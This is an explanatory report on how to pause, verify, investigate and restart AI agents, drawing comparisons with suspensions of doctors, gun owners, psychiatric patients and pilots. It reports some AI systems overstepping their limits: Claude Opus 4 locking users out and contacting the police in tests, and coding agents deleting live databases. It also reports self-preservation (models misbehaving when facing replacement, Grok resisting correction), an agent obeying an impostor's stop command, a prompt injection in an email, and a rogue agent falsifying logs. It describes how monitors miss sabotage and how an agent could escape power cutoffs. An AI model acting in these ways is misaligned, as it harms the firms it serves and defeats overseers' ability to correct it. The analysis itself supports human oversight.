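However, most of the monitor's success may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 of the research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every run of the first two types, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent), about the same as the monitor. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the number of violations may also be inflated, because the classifier recorded whether an agent had sent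 an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it had first removed the sensitive parts.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in an ordinary business, where violations are rarer. Suppose one in every 1,000 runs of the payment agent goes wrong. At the monitor's error rates, those 1,000 runs would produce about 118 false alarms and at most one real one, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only about 0.8 per cent. That is below the 2 per cent or so that the earlier calculation required to justify an overnight pause. Such an alarm is still a good reason to hold the next payment for a few minutes while someone looks at it. The manager can pause the agent if that person also finds an account that nobody recognises.

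Monitors detect deliberate sabotage less reliably. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after the breach.

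### Checking who gave the order

A stop command can be an attack. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues studied AI agents on a public messaging platform. A stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. It shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. The agent had identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check.

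The program should verify stop commands itself and not leave that decision to the model, because a convincing message can fool the model. One common method is a digital signature. The manager's device signs the command with a secret key, and the program uses the matching public key to confirm the signature. The command should also name the agent and include a number that is valid only once, so that nobody can record the command and send it again later.

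The impostor did far more damage by having the agent delete its files and hand over its privileges than by having it shut down. A pause that saves everything is much easier to undo, so a firm can let more people order one. The manufacturer might let anyone in finance pause the agent but require two named managers to approve a restart. It might also forbid the agent from deleting its files or transferring its privileges based only on a chat message.

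Strict authentication can also prevent a needed suspension. If only the finance manager holds a key and is on a plane, the fourth payment will go out. The firm should give keys to several people and agree with the bank on a telephone procedure for when no keyholder is available.

### What a safe state requires

Putting the payment agent in a safe state takes more than freezing the program. Someone also has to deal with the actions the agent left pending and preserve what the firm needs to investigate and restart it.

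The technician first lists the pending actions, including payments in the bank's queue, emails set to go out overnight and tasks the agent has scheduled on other systems. The manager then decides whether to finish each action, cancel it or hand it to a colleague. Cancelling all of them would be a mistake. For example, if the agent has moved money out of one of the firm's accounts but not yet into another, someone should complete the transfer.

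Stopping the agent does not undo actions it has completed. The three payments have left the account, and the supplier's staff may have read an email confirming them. The firm can ask the bank to recall the money and can send a correction, but both are new actions that may fail. Perez notes that many agents in use lack safeguards such as rollback, the ability to return a system to an earlier state. Even with rollback, a firm can restore only its own systems.

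Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm. Suppose the technician resets the agent's memory to noon on Thursday, before the suspicious email arrived. The agent has no record of the 25 genuine payments it made that afternoon and may make them again. The technician therefore has to compare the restored memory with the bank's records before the agent resumes. The firm can reduce the danger by giving every payment a unique reference, so the bank can reject a second payment with the same reference.

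Investigators also need the original memory, because it may contain the forged invoice or the planted instructions. The technician should copy it before changing anything. The logs, which record what the agent did and when, belong on a system the agent cannot write to. In a scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, a rogue agent gives its operator falsified logs for weeks, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

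An overnight pause does not affect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The AI company stores them and uses the same ones for its other customers. But the company may retire the model during a suspension that lasts months. The manufacturer would then have to restart its agent with a different model, which might handle invoices differently.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic could therefore reverse a model's retirement by running it again. However, it did not promise to keep old models available to customers, so the manufacturer can't rely on the commitment to restart its agent.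 Stored weights also have to be protected from theft, especially those of the most dangerous models.

### Bringing the agent back in stages

On Friday morning the supplier confirms that it never changed its bank. The technician finds that the agent had followed instructions hidden in an email. If the account had turned out to be genuine, the manager could have restored all the agent's permissions at once. Instead, the firm has to fix the weakness before it restarts the agent. It removes the email from the agent's working memory, replaces every credential the agent could use and requires a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. It also looks for accounts and scheduled tasks that the agent may have created, since these could cause the same problem after the restart.

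Next, the technician runs the agent on a copy of Thursday's inbox with a simulated bank account, so that no real money can move. If the agent rejects the same email again, that shows only that the firm has blocked that particular attack, so the technician should also include rewritten versions of it. The test should include plenty of ordinary invoices too, to check that the agent can still do its job.

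The agent then gets its permissions back gradually:

1. It reads invoices and drafts payments, but cannot send them.
2. It sends payments that an employee has approved.
3. It pays known accounts by itself, up to a daily limit.
4. It returns to its previous permissions.

The firm should decide in advance how much evidence it needs before moving to the next stage. A few days without errors may prove very little. If an agent makes n payments without an error, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its true error rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 40 correct payments, the error rate could still be as high as 7 or 8 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 correct payments, and even then it applies only if future invoices resemble those in the trial, which an attacker will try to prevent.

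Someone other than the finance manager should approve each stage, because the finance manager may be too cautious after losing €540,000. The manager of the automation project has a reason to hurry, so an internal auditor with no stake in either outcome would be a better choice. Anthropic also brought back Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June 2026, in stages, after training a filter against the weakness that had worried the government. In Perez's view, current rules on stopping AI almost entirely lack this kind of structured reopening.

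### Cutting the power

The manufacturer can halt its own agent because it controls the program and the credentials. The government may have to intervene if an operator has lost control, and the usual suggestion is to pull the plug. Colgan and colleagues examined whether US authorities could do this and concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law."

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while creating more credentials for itself. The model's developer cannot turn the agent off because the licence gave it no control over the adapted version or the hardware. The researchers chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines because officials might disregard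 the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power can fail, including trouble finding the machines, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The machines are hard to find because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a model can run at many smaller, less visible sites. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

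The main problem with cutting off an agent's power is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

In an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the U.S. Energy Department temporarily order almost any change to how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The section refers to temporary connections and to the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, but it does not mention disconnecting a particular customer to stop what that customer is doing.

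The department has also used its emergency powers to take data centres off the grid for a different purpose, preventing blackouts during hot weather. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the department had issued six such orders since May for PJM Interconnection, a large grid operator, and had just issued one for another operator. The orders let the operators make data centres switch to their own backup generators, so an AI agent in one of those data centres would have kept running.

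The data centre's operator is in a much better position, since its staff can switch off the machines and the generators. Colgan and colleagues list this step before disconnection from the grid. They warn that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and that a court order would take time. They consider the courts the realistic route if private firms won't act, and the grid at best a weak backstop. None of these options would help against an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can find it.

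### Processors that stop when a licence expires

Some researchers would build the halt into the processors. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence and stop if nobody renews it. The design follows the same principle as chemical plant valves that move to their safe positions when they lose power.

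In a typical scheme, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority. The authority returns a digitally signed licence that contains the number and allows a limited amount of use. The chip checks the signature, runs until the licence is used up and then requests another. Because the number changes each time, old licences cannot be reused. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent checking circuits in each chip, which would make them hard to bypass by tampering.

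The length of the licence determines how fast a halt takes effect. If licences last seven days and the authority decides at a random moment to stop renewing one, the chip will keep running for another three and a half days on average, and a rogue agent could do a great deal in that time. With one-hour licences the average delay falls to half an hour, but any failure of the licensing service that lasts longer than an hour will stop every chip that depends on it, including those running a hospital's systems. An attacker could cause such a failure, and someone who stole the authority's signing key could keep a rogue system running.

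Letting a chip's licence expire also stops every agent it serves, not only the dangerous one. Some may stop halfway through a task, such as a payment, unless their operators get enough warning to save their work. The authority could also shut down any company that relied on the chips, or threaten to.

Versions of this technology already exist, but the Center for a New American Security says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips contained the mechanism. Even then, chips already in use would keep working without a licence, and an escaped agent could run on those.

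## Studies of suspending people, by institutions and by machines

A technician can freeze the payment agent on Thursday and restart it on Friday with its records intact, but a doctor, gun owner or psychiatric patient goes on living during a suspension, with rent to pay and an absence to explain to an employer. Judges rarely learn what happens to the people they suspend, but researchers have followed some of them. The evidence is strongest for psychiatric detention and weakest for doctors.

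### Doctors under investigation

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, can ask a tribunal to restrict a doctor before anyone has decided whether an allegation is true. Under the GMC's June 2025 guidance, *Decisions on interim orders (Doctors)*, the tribunal makes an interim order if one is necessary to protect the public, or otherwise necessary in the public interest or the doctor's own interests. GMC staff apply a lower threshold and refer a case if they think an order may be needed. The tribunal makes no findings of fact, but considers whether the concern is credible and whether there is a real and immediate risk to patients.

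The public-interest ground allows a tribunal to suspend a doctor who poses no apparent danger to patients if public confidence in the profession would otherwise suffer seriously, for example after a criminal charge unrelated to medicine. Loss of confidence is much harder to measure than an injury to a patient.

The tribunal should suspend the doctor only if conditions, such as limits on the doctor's work, would not be enough. Either kind of order can last up to 18 months. It must be reviewed within six months and at least every six months after that, and the doctor can ask for an earlier review once three months have passed since the last one. The GMC must go to court to extend an order beyond its original term. The court can grant any number of extensions, each of up to 12 months.

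Those extensions matter because investigations are slow. According to the MDU, an organisation that defends doctors, cases take close to two years. Pulse Today reported that 180 cases had been open for three years or more, up from 159 a year earlier. A doctor suspended at the start of an average case would therefore reach the 18-month limit before the allegation was decided.

In 2025, tribunals considered 350 new cases, according to the GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026). They suspended 55 doctors, imposed conditions on 229 and made no order in 66 cases. The GMC counts each year's decisions and does not follow each doctor to an outcome, so its statistics don't show how many of the 55 were later cleared. Its case examiners closed 309 of 679 investigations without action that year, and tribunals found no impairment in 34 of 160 final hearings. But those totals include many doctors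 who were never suspended, and the suspended doctors probably faced more serious allegations.

Even a proper clearance rate would be an imperfect measure of wrongful suspensions, because the final tribunal decides whether a doctor is fit to practise, not whether he or she would have hurt a patient in the meantime. A doctor found unfit for lying on a job application, for example, might have treated everyone safely.

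Missed suspensions are no easier to count. Parallel Parliament's *Doctors* (2025) records a parliamentary question from October 2025 that asked what proportion of doctors accused of sexual misconduct had received an interim suspension since 2018. A health minister replied that the department did not hold the information. The Independent describes an Oxford transplant surgeon whose interim conditions required him only to tell the GMC where he was working. A tribunal later found that he had sexually harassed female colleagues and suspended him for eight months. The weak conditions look like a mistake, but they count as a missed suspension only if he harmed someone while they applied.

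Suspension also makes it harder for a doctor to return to work. The GMC accepts that suspended doctors have less opportunity to keep their skills up to date and to show that they can work safely, so a long suspension can itself be a reason for caution about ending it. The MDU reports considerable stress among members in long-running cases, though it has an interest in saying so. An internal GMC review in 2014 found that 28 doctors died by suicide or suspected suicide while under investigation between 2005 and 2013. Many already had a mental illness or an addiction, and the review could not separate the effect of suspension from that of being accused.

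### Taking away guns for a limited time

An extreme risk protection order temporarily bars someone from having guns. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 American states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing such orders by May 2024. Under most of these laws, a judge can first issue an emergency order without hearing from the gun owner. To protect the right to a prompt hearing, the court then offers one between seven days and a month later, depending on the state. There the state must prove that the person is still dangerous, typically by clear and convincing evidence. If it succeeds, the order lasts up to a year in most states.

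The order removes one means of doing harm and leaves the person free to work and live at home. The rationale for using it to prevent suicide is that about nine in ten people who attempt suicide with a gun die, while about nine in ten who use other means survive. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Keeping guns away during a crisis can therefore save a person's life even if nothing else about their situation improves.

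Swanson and colleagues followed 4,583 people who had received orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington, for an average of about two years. Forty-five died by suicide, 20 of them with a gun. The researchers had no records of attempts that people survived, so they estimated the number of lives saved in three steps:

1. They divided the deaths from each method by that method's known fatality rate. This gave about 22 attempts with guns and 794 by other means.
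2. They assumed that without the orders, 39 per cent of those 794 attempts would have involved a gun. About 315 people would then have died.
3. They subtracted the 45 actual deaths, which left about 269 deaths averted, or one for every 17 orders.

Using a newer estimate that 28 per cent of the attempts would have involved a gun, about 23 orders are needed to avert one death. Among the 2,850 people whose case files mentioned a risk of suicide, the number is 13 with the older estimate and 18 with the newer one.

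The estimate depends heavily on a few deaths. If a method kills one in a hundred people who attempt it, a single death counts as a hundred attempts, which the 39 per cent assumption converts to about 35 averted suicides. A death by a method that kills half of those who attempt it adds only about a third of an averted suicide. Deaths by the rarely fatal methods must account for more than 700 of the 794 attempts. Swanson and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error.

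The method also can't detect harm. If the humiliation of losing their guns led some people to attempt suicide by other means, the calculation would count up to one more life saved by the orders for about every three extra attempts. It also misses some benefit, because it doesn't count people who got help and never made an attempt.

Other evidence gives the estimate some support. Guns accounted for 44 per cent of the suicides in the study, compared with about 70 per cent among men in the five states with the most gun owners. Swanson and colleagues also cite a study that compared Indiana and Connecticut with statistical models of similar states without such laws. The laws were associated with falls in gun suicides of 7.5 per cent in Indiana over ten years and 13.7 per cent in Connecticut over a later period. A study of San Diego County found no significant effect on suicide or violent crime,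 but courts there had issued only 355 orders in a population of 2.6 million.

Only eight of the 20 gun deaths happened while an order was in force; the other 12 happened after the person had become eligible to get their guns back. Swanson and colleagues suggest that courts could require a risk assessment before an order expires, and renew it if the danger remains. Automatic expiry protects gun owners from orders that nobody remembers to end, but it works badly if nobody first checks whether the person is still dangerous.

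If the figure of 17 is right, 16 other people lose their guns for each suicide prevented, although some of those 16 orders may prevent violence against others. By Posner's inequality, this is worthwhile if one death is worse than 16 temporary losses of a gun. Many people would readily accept that exchange, but they might not if the 16 also lost their jobs.

### Detaining people in a mental health crisis

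In Pennsylvania, an emergency physician who judges someone a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness can detain that person in hospital for up to five days. A longer stay needs a court's approval. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied what happened to people after these decisions in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

Physicians try to hold the most dangerous patients, so comparing patients who were held with those who were released would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues used the fact that physicians in these emergency departments generally take the next case on the list, so whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient physician is largely a matter of luck. The strictest 5 per cent of physicians hospitalise at least 93 per cent of the people they evaluate, while the most lenient 5 per cent hospitalise at most 64 per cent.

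Suppose that 1,000 patients see strict physicians, who hospitalise 930 of them, and 1,000 similar patients see lenient ones, who hospitalise 640. The extra 290 are borderline cases, whom some physicians would hold and others would release. If three more patients die in the strict physicians' group than in the lenient physicians' group, hospitalisation has caused about one extra death per 100 borderline patients.

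The study covered 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. About 43 per cent were borderline. For those patients, Emanuel and colleagues estimated the following risks:

| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospitalisation nearly doubled both of the dangers it was meant to prevent. The most likely explanation is that it disrupted people's lives. Their earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, or about 19 per cent of what employed patients had been earning. Shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalisation led to more outpatient care or better use of medication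 afterwards. They also found no significant loss of earnings among patients held for five days or fewer, which suggests that longer stays caused most of the lost earnings.

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that physicians got their patients at random and that they affected later outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalise. Some evidence supports the first assumption, since characteristics such as age, sex and education helped to predict who was hospitalised, but not whether a patient saw a strict physician. The second assumption is impossible to test directly. It is more plausible because other doctors treat the patient on the ward, but a lenient physician might also be better at calming people or finding a relative to stay with them. In that case the study would still measure the effect of seeing a stricter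 physician, but not the effect of the hospital stay alone.

The findings don't apply to patients whom every physician would hospitalise. A simple comparison of all the patients showed no significant difference in deaths or charges. This could be because detention helped the clearest cases and harmed the borderline ones, although other explanations are possible. Physicians in the county hospitalised 78 per cent of the people they evaluated. Where the rate is lower, borderline patients would probably be more seriously ill and might benefit from being hospitalised.

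### Where to set the trigger

Posner's inequality is based on the assumption that a halt prevents the feared harm. For the borderline patients in Pittsburgh, the halt made the harm more likely, so putting a higher value on human life strengthens the case for releasing them. A designer therefore has to check whether a suspension reduces the danger before working out how probable the danger must be to justify it.

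Detention can save lives on average and still do harm in borderline cases. Suppose that detaining 50 clearly dangerous patients prevents five deaths, and detaining 50 borderline patients causes one. A hospital that detains all 100 prevents four deaths on balance, but it would prevent five if it detained only the clearly dangerous patients. Officials who loosen the trigger because detention works on average will mostly add borderline patients. The estimate of one life saved per 17 gun orders is also an average, so it can't settle whether judges should issue more orders.

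The two studies support a low threshold for removing a specific means of harm and a much higher one for halting everything a person does. The comparison is rough, because only one of the methods could detect harm. But it fits the mechanism Emanuel and colleagues propose, since a gun order does not stop anyone from going to work.

A hospital could require a second physician to agree to a borderline detention. The outcome would then depend less on who was on duty, but some dangerous people would be released. A hospital could also reduce the harm detention does by helping patients contact their employers, since Emanuel and colleagues report that patients rarely get the chance to call before they are admitted.

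Companies could study pauses of AI agents in the same way. If staff take turns responding to alarms, and some pause agents more readily than others, a company can compare what happened after each person's shifts. It would then learn whether its borderline pauses prevent losses or cause them.

### A fighter jet that takes over from its pilot

A machine can also suspend a person's control, and the F-16 fighter does so when its pilot is about to fly into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn or become too absorbed in a target to check the altimeter. Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares its position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft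 upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's three design requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must still be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
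3. **Prevent collisions.**

The system's whole purpose comes last because of the risks of unnecessary takeovers. According to the FAA VAIL project, these takeovers, known as nuisance fly-ups, can distract or disorient a pilot. A pilot who gets too many of them may also switch the system off. The system therefore does nothing if there is doubt about whether the danger is real or its manoeuvre will help. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule instead pauses the agent when there is doubt. Both choices are reasonable, because pausing software for an hour is rarely fatal, whereas a sudden climb could be if another jet is flying a few metres away.

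The engineers could be so cautious because the takeover is fast. The closer the aircraft gets to the ground, the stronger the evidence that the pilot will not pull up, and a manoeuvre that starts immediately can wait until very late. The same applies to other halts. A firm that can stop its payment agent in one second can wait for better evidence than a firm that needs ten minutes to find the right technician.

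The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes three-quarters of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. The laboratory helped to develop the system, so it is not a neutral judge. But these saves are more convincing than most claims of averted harm, because the system intervenes when almost no time is left for anything else to prevent the crash.

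The laboratory's tally leaves out unwanted activations, so it can't show how well the system has met the second requirement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the development team concluded early on that the system had to be "nuisance free". *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper by the system's designers, argues that such a system can "basically eliminate nuisances". The designers worked out what pilots would consider a nuisance partly by testing a pilot-activated version.

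The F-16 also has unusual advantages. The ground doesn't move and can't deceive anyone, the pilot wants to avoid it as much as the designers do, and the takeover ends within seconds. Automatic control is much more dangerous when it acts on wrong information, as when software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly overrode pilots.

### Platforms and chatbots that shut people out

Online platforms suspend far more people than any air force does, and for much longer. On 6 January 2021, while supporters of Donald Trump were attacking the US Capitol, Trump posted two messages on Facebook expressing sympathy for them. Facebook blocked him from posting for 24 hours, then extended the block indefinitely the next day. Two weeks later it referred the decision to the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review such cases.

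The Board ruled in May 2021 that Facebook had been right to suspend Trump, given the immediate risk of further violence, but wrong to do so indefinitely. Facebook's usual penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. An indefinite suspension was none of these, and Facebook had published no criteria for ending it. The Board gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty and justify it. It also recommended that Facebook assess whether the risk of serious harm had receded before restoring an influential user's account.

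The Board had in effect required an end date and conditions for resumption. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years from 7 January 2021 and promised to consult experts on the danger before lifting it. The company, by then called Meta, restored the account in early 2023 with heavier penalties for new violations. The Board's review came four months after the suspension began. A review that slow would come too late to help a politician whom a platform wrongly silenced in the last weeks of a campaign.

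People at Facebook made the decision about Trump, but an AI system can now make a much smaller one by itself. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end a conversation in its chat app if a user is persistently abusive. Anthropic was uncertain whether the models have any welfare to protect, and introduced the feature as an easy precaution in case they do. Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic told it not to end a conversation if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

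The user can't send more messages in that conversation, but can start a new one immediately or go back and edit an earlier message. A mistake therefore does very little harm, so Anthropic can leave the decision to the model without a hearing or an appeal. Closing the user's whole account on the model's judgement would be harder to justify, especially if the account held years of work.

### Should an AI halt a human on its own judgement?

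Suppose the payment agent finds evidence that the finance manager is the thief. It could refuse to make the next payment, report the evidence to the internal auditor, or lock the manager out of the firm's bank account. In tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police when it found what appeared to be serious wrongdoing. The testers had given it wide access and told it to take initiative.

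One argument for letting an AI resist people is that they are sometimes wrong or in no condition to decide. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, objects that most AI systems built to cooperate with people obey instructions rigidly, even when obedience is counterproductive or unsafe. Mirsky argues for "intelligent disobedience", a term also used for guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to walk into traffic. How far an AI should go would depend on its level of autonomy, and Mirsky proposes a scale of these levels and some initial boundaries. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the idea mathematically, with one party moving first and the other deciding how to respond.

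A guide dog that refuses to cross a road halts its owner in a limited way, because the owner can still drop the harness and walk. The payment agent's refusal to send a suspicious payment would be similar, because the manager could still send it by hand. Locking the manager out would remove that option and require the agent to be right about much more, including who else can pay the wages on Friday.

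Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. It wants Claude to prefer cautious options to drastic unilateral action. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but Anthropic wants it to object in order to avoid taking part in a wrong, rather than to steer the outcome. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be justified once other options have run out, but asks Claude to rule this out for now because it does not think the model's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could be serious.

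The constitution gives several reasons for caution. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, and can't always check what it is told or take time to consult a colleague. People also try to deceive it. If the agent could suspend people, anyone able to forge convincing evidence could get the finance manager suspended by emailing it to the agent.

The main objection to this policy is that it will sometimes permit a disaster. If the manager is about to wire the firm's last million euros abroad and the auditor is asleep, refusing to help won't stop the transfer, because the manager doesn't need the agent. A human clerk who blocked it might deserve praise. The policy is easier to defend if someone has arranged a better option beforehand. The firm could authorise its software to hold any transfer above €100,000 for two hours, whoever orders it, and alert two directors. The software would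 then be applying a rule that people had approved, with a narrow trigger and a quick review, much as the F-16 does.

As AI models become more reliable, the case for giving them more discretion will improve, and on some questions they may already judge better than a tired manager. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The physicians in Pittsburgh disagreed with one another, so one physician's bad judgement did not decide every case in the county. Their disagreement also allowed Emanuel and colleagues to discover that borderline detentions did harm. If a single model had made all 16,630 decisions by the same standard, there would have been no lenient physicians to compare it with.

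## What the AI incident record shows about stopping

Researchers who study halted AI systems work mostly from public reports of harm, and have no equivalent of the hospital and court records from Allegheny County. Perez's main statistical study of those reports uses the AI Incident Database, which lists events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. A nonprofit maintains the database, drawing mainly on news reports.

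### How the study worked

Perez developed coding rules from 80 of the 1,480 incidents that were in the database in May 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then applied the rules to the other 1,400. For each incident, a model read the database's summary and up to eight reports. Neither model saw the other's answers.

The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it. That last judgement had four possible answers:

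- A stop was available and someone used it.
- A stop was available but nobody used it.
- A stop was possible but something was missing. Either nobody had built the technology, or the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to compel its use.
- No stop was possible, even in principle.

Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases personally and settled the rest with tie-breaking rules. Perez fixed the coding rules before the models started, but the tie-breaking rules came after both models had finished and Perez had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents.

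### Who stops harmful systems

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents. In the other 241, an institution usually did. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts in 2016, California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Built-in cutoffs, which are what people usually mean by "kill switch", accounted for only 13 per cent of stops.

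These counts depend on what qualifies as a stop, and Perez's examples are hard to reconcile. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not qualify. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The court orders include an Australian ruling against an automated debt-collection scheme, although the government had already stopped using that method to raise debts.

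In a more recent case, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial. According to the city's notice, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1825* (2026), the service will stay suspended until an investigation has found the cause and confirmed that the bus is safe. This is a clear example of a suspension with a condition for resuming, but it also came after the harm was done.

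Perez's results also don't separate suspensions from terminations, so they can't show how many of the 241 systems ran again.

### Missing law, missing technology and unused switches

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. Legal authority was missing in another 506, and technology was missing in the remaining 126. Perez concludes that the main obstacle to stopping a harmful system usually lies in law and institutions, and less often in technology.

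The pattern reverses for physical harm, where the missing element was legal in only 13 of 64 cases. It also reverses for AI agents, which Perez calls agentic systems. Perez's published percentages and counts give the following breakdown by autonomy, with the third row worked out by subtraction:

| | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
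| Something stopped the system | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

**In the 82 agentic incidents that nothing stopped, the most common failure was that a stop was available but nobody used it.** This accounts for 47 of the incidents, compared with 30 for missing technology, which Perez emphasises. The 47 may be somewhat too high because one of the tie-breaking rules put disputed cases in that category.

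A stop may go unused because nobody sees a reason to use it. In a first-person account in the AI Incident Database, a user describes a coding agent that announced it would run "terraform destroy" to clean up some newly created resources. The user could have stopped the agent but let it continue because the explanation seemed logical, and the command wiped out the live systems of a course platform.

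Other agents act too quickly for a person to stop them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task and deleted a rental platform's data in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. A rule that held every deletion for an hour might have prevented the loss.

Most of Perez's agentic incidents don't resemble either of these cases, because the category includes driverless cars and patrol robots. Two-thirds of the 120 incidents involved physical harm, and only six of the 30 technology gaps concerned software agents. Perez's snapshot also predates the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 incidents added to the database between May and July.

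Resistance to being stopped appears in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Either could have happened without a plan to avoid shutdown.

### Why autonomous systems are stopped more often

The share of incidents with a stop is 18 per cent for non-agentic systems and 32 per cent for agentic ones, and the difference remains when Perez allows for the type of harm. Perez does not settle whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The difference may also arise because many of the machines are vehicles, which regulators can already take off the road by suspending a permit, while no comparable permit exists for a program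 that ranks job applicants.

The way incidents become public could also produce such a pattern. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of agent-related events. Where a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records on simple assistants and 54 per cent of those on fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers and companies disclosing weaknesses, usually before anyone was hurt, so Kumar and colleagues decline to attribute the difference to autonomy. Similar caution applies to Perez's figures, because news outlets are more likely to report the grounding of a robotaxi fleet than the withdrawal of a spreadsheet tool.

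### How reliable is the coding?

In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. But because the right answer was so often "nothing", they would have agreed about 63 per cent of the time if they had given the same mix of answers at random. On whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents, against about 41 per cent by chance.

Even where they agreed, both could be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 agreed cases and changed the coding in five. These were deliberately chosen as hard and serious cases, so the rate can't be applied to the whole database, but it fits other evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions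 both got wrong. Using models from rival companies is therefore a weaker check than it appears.

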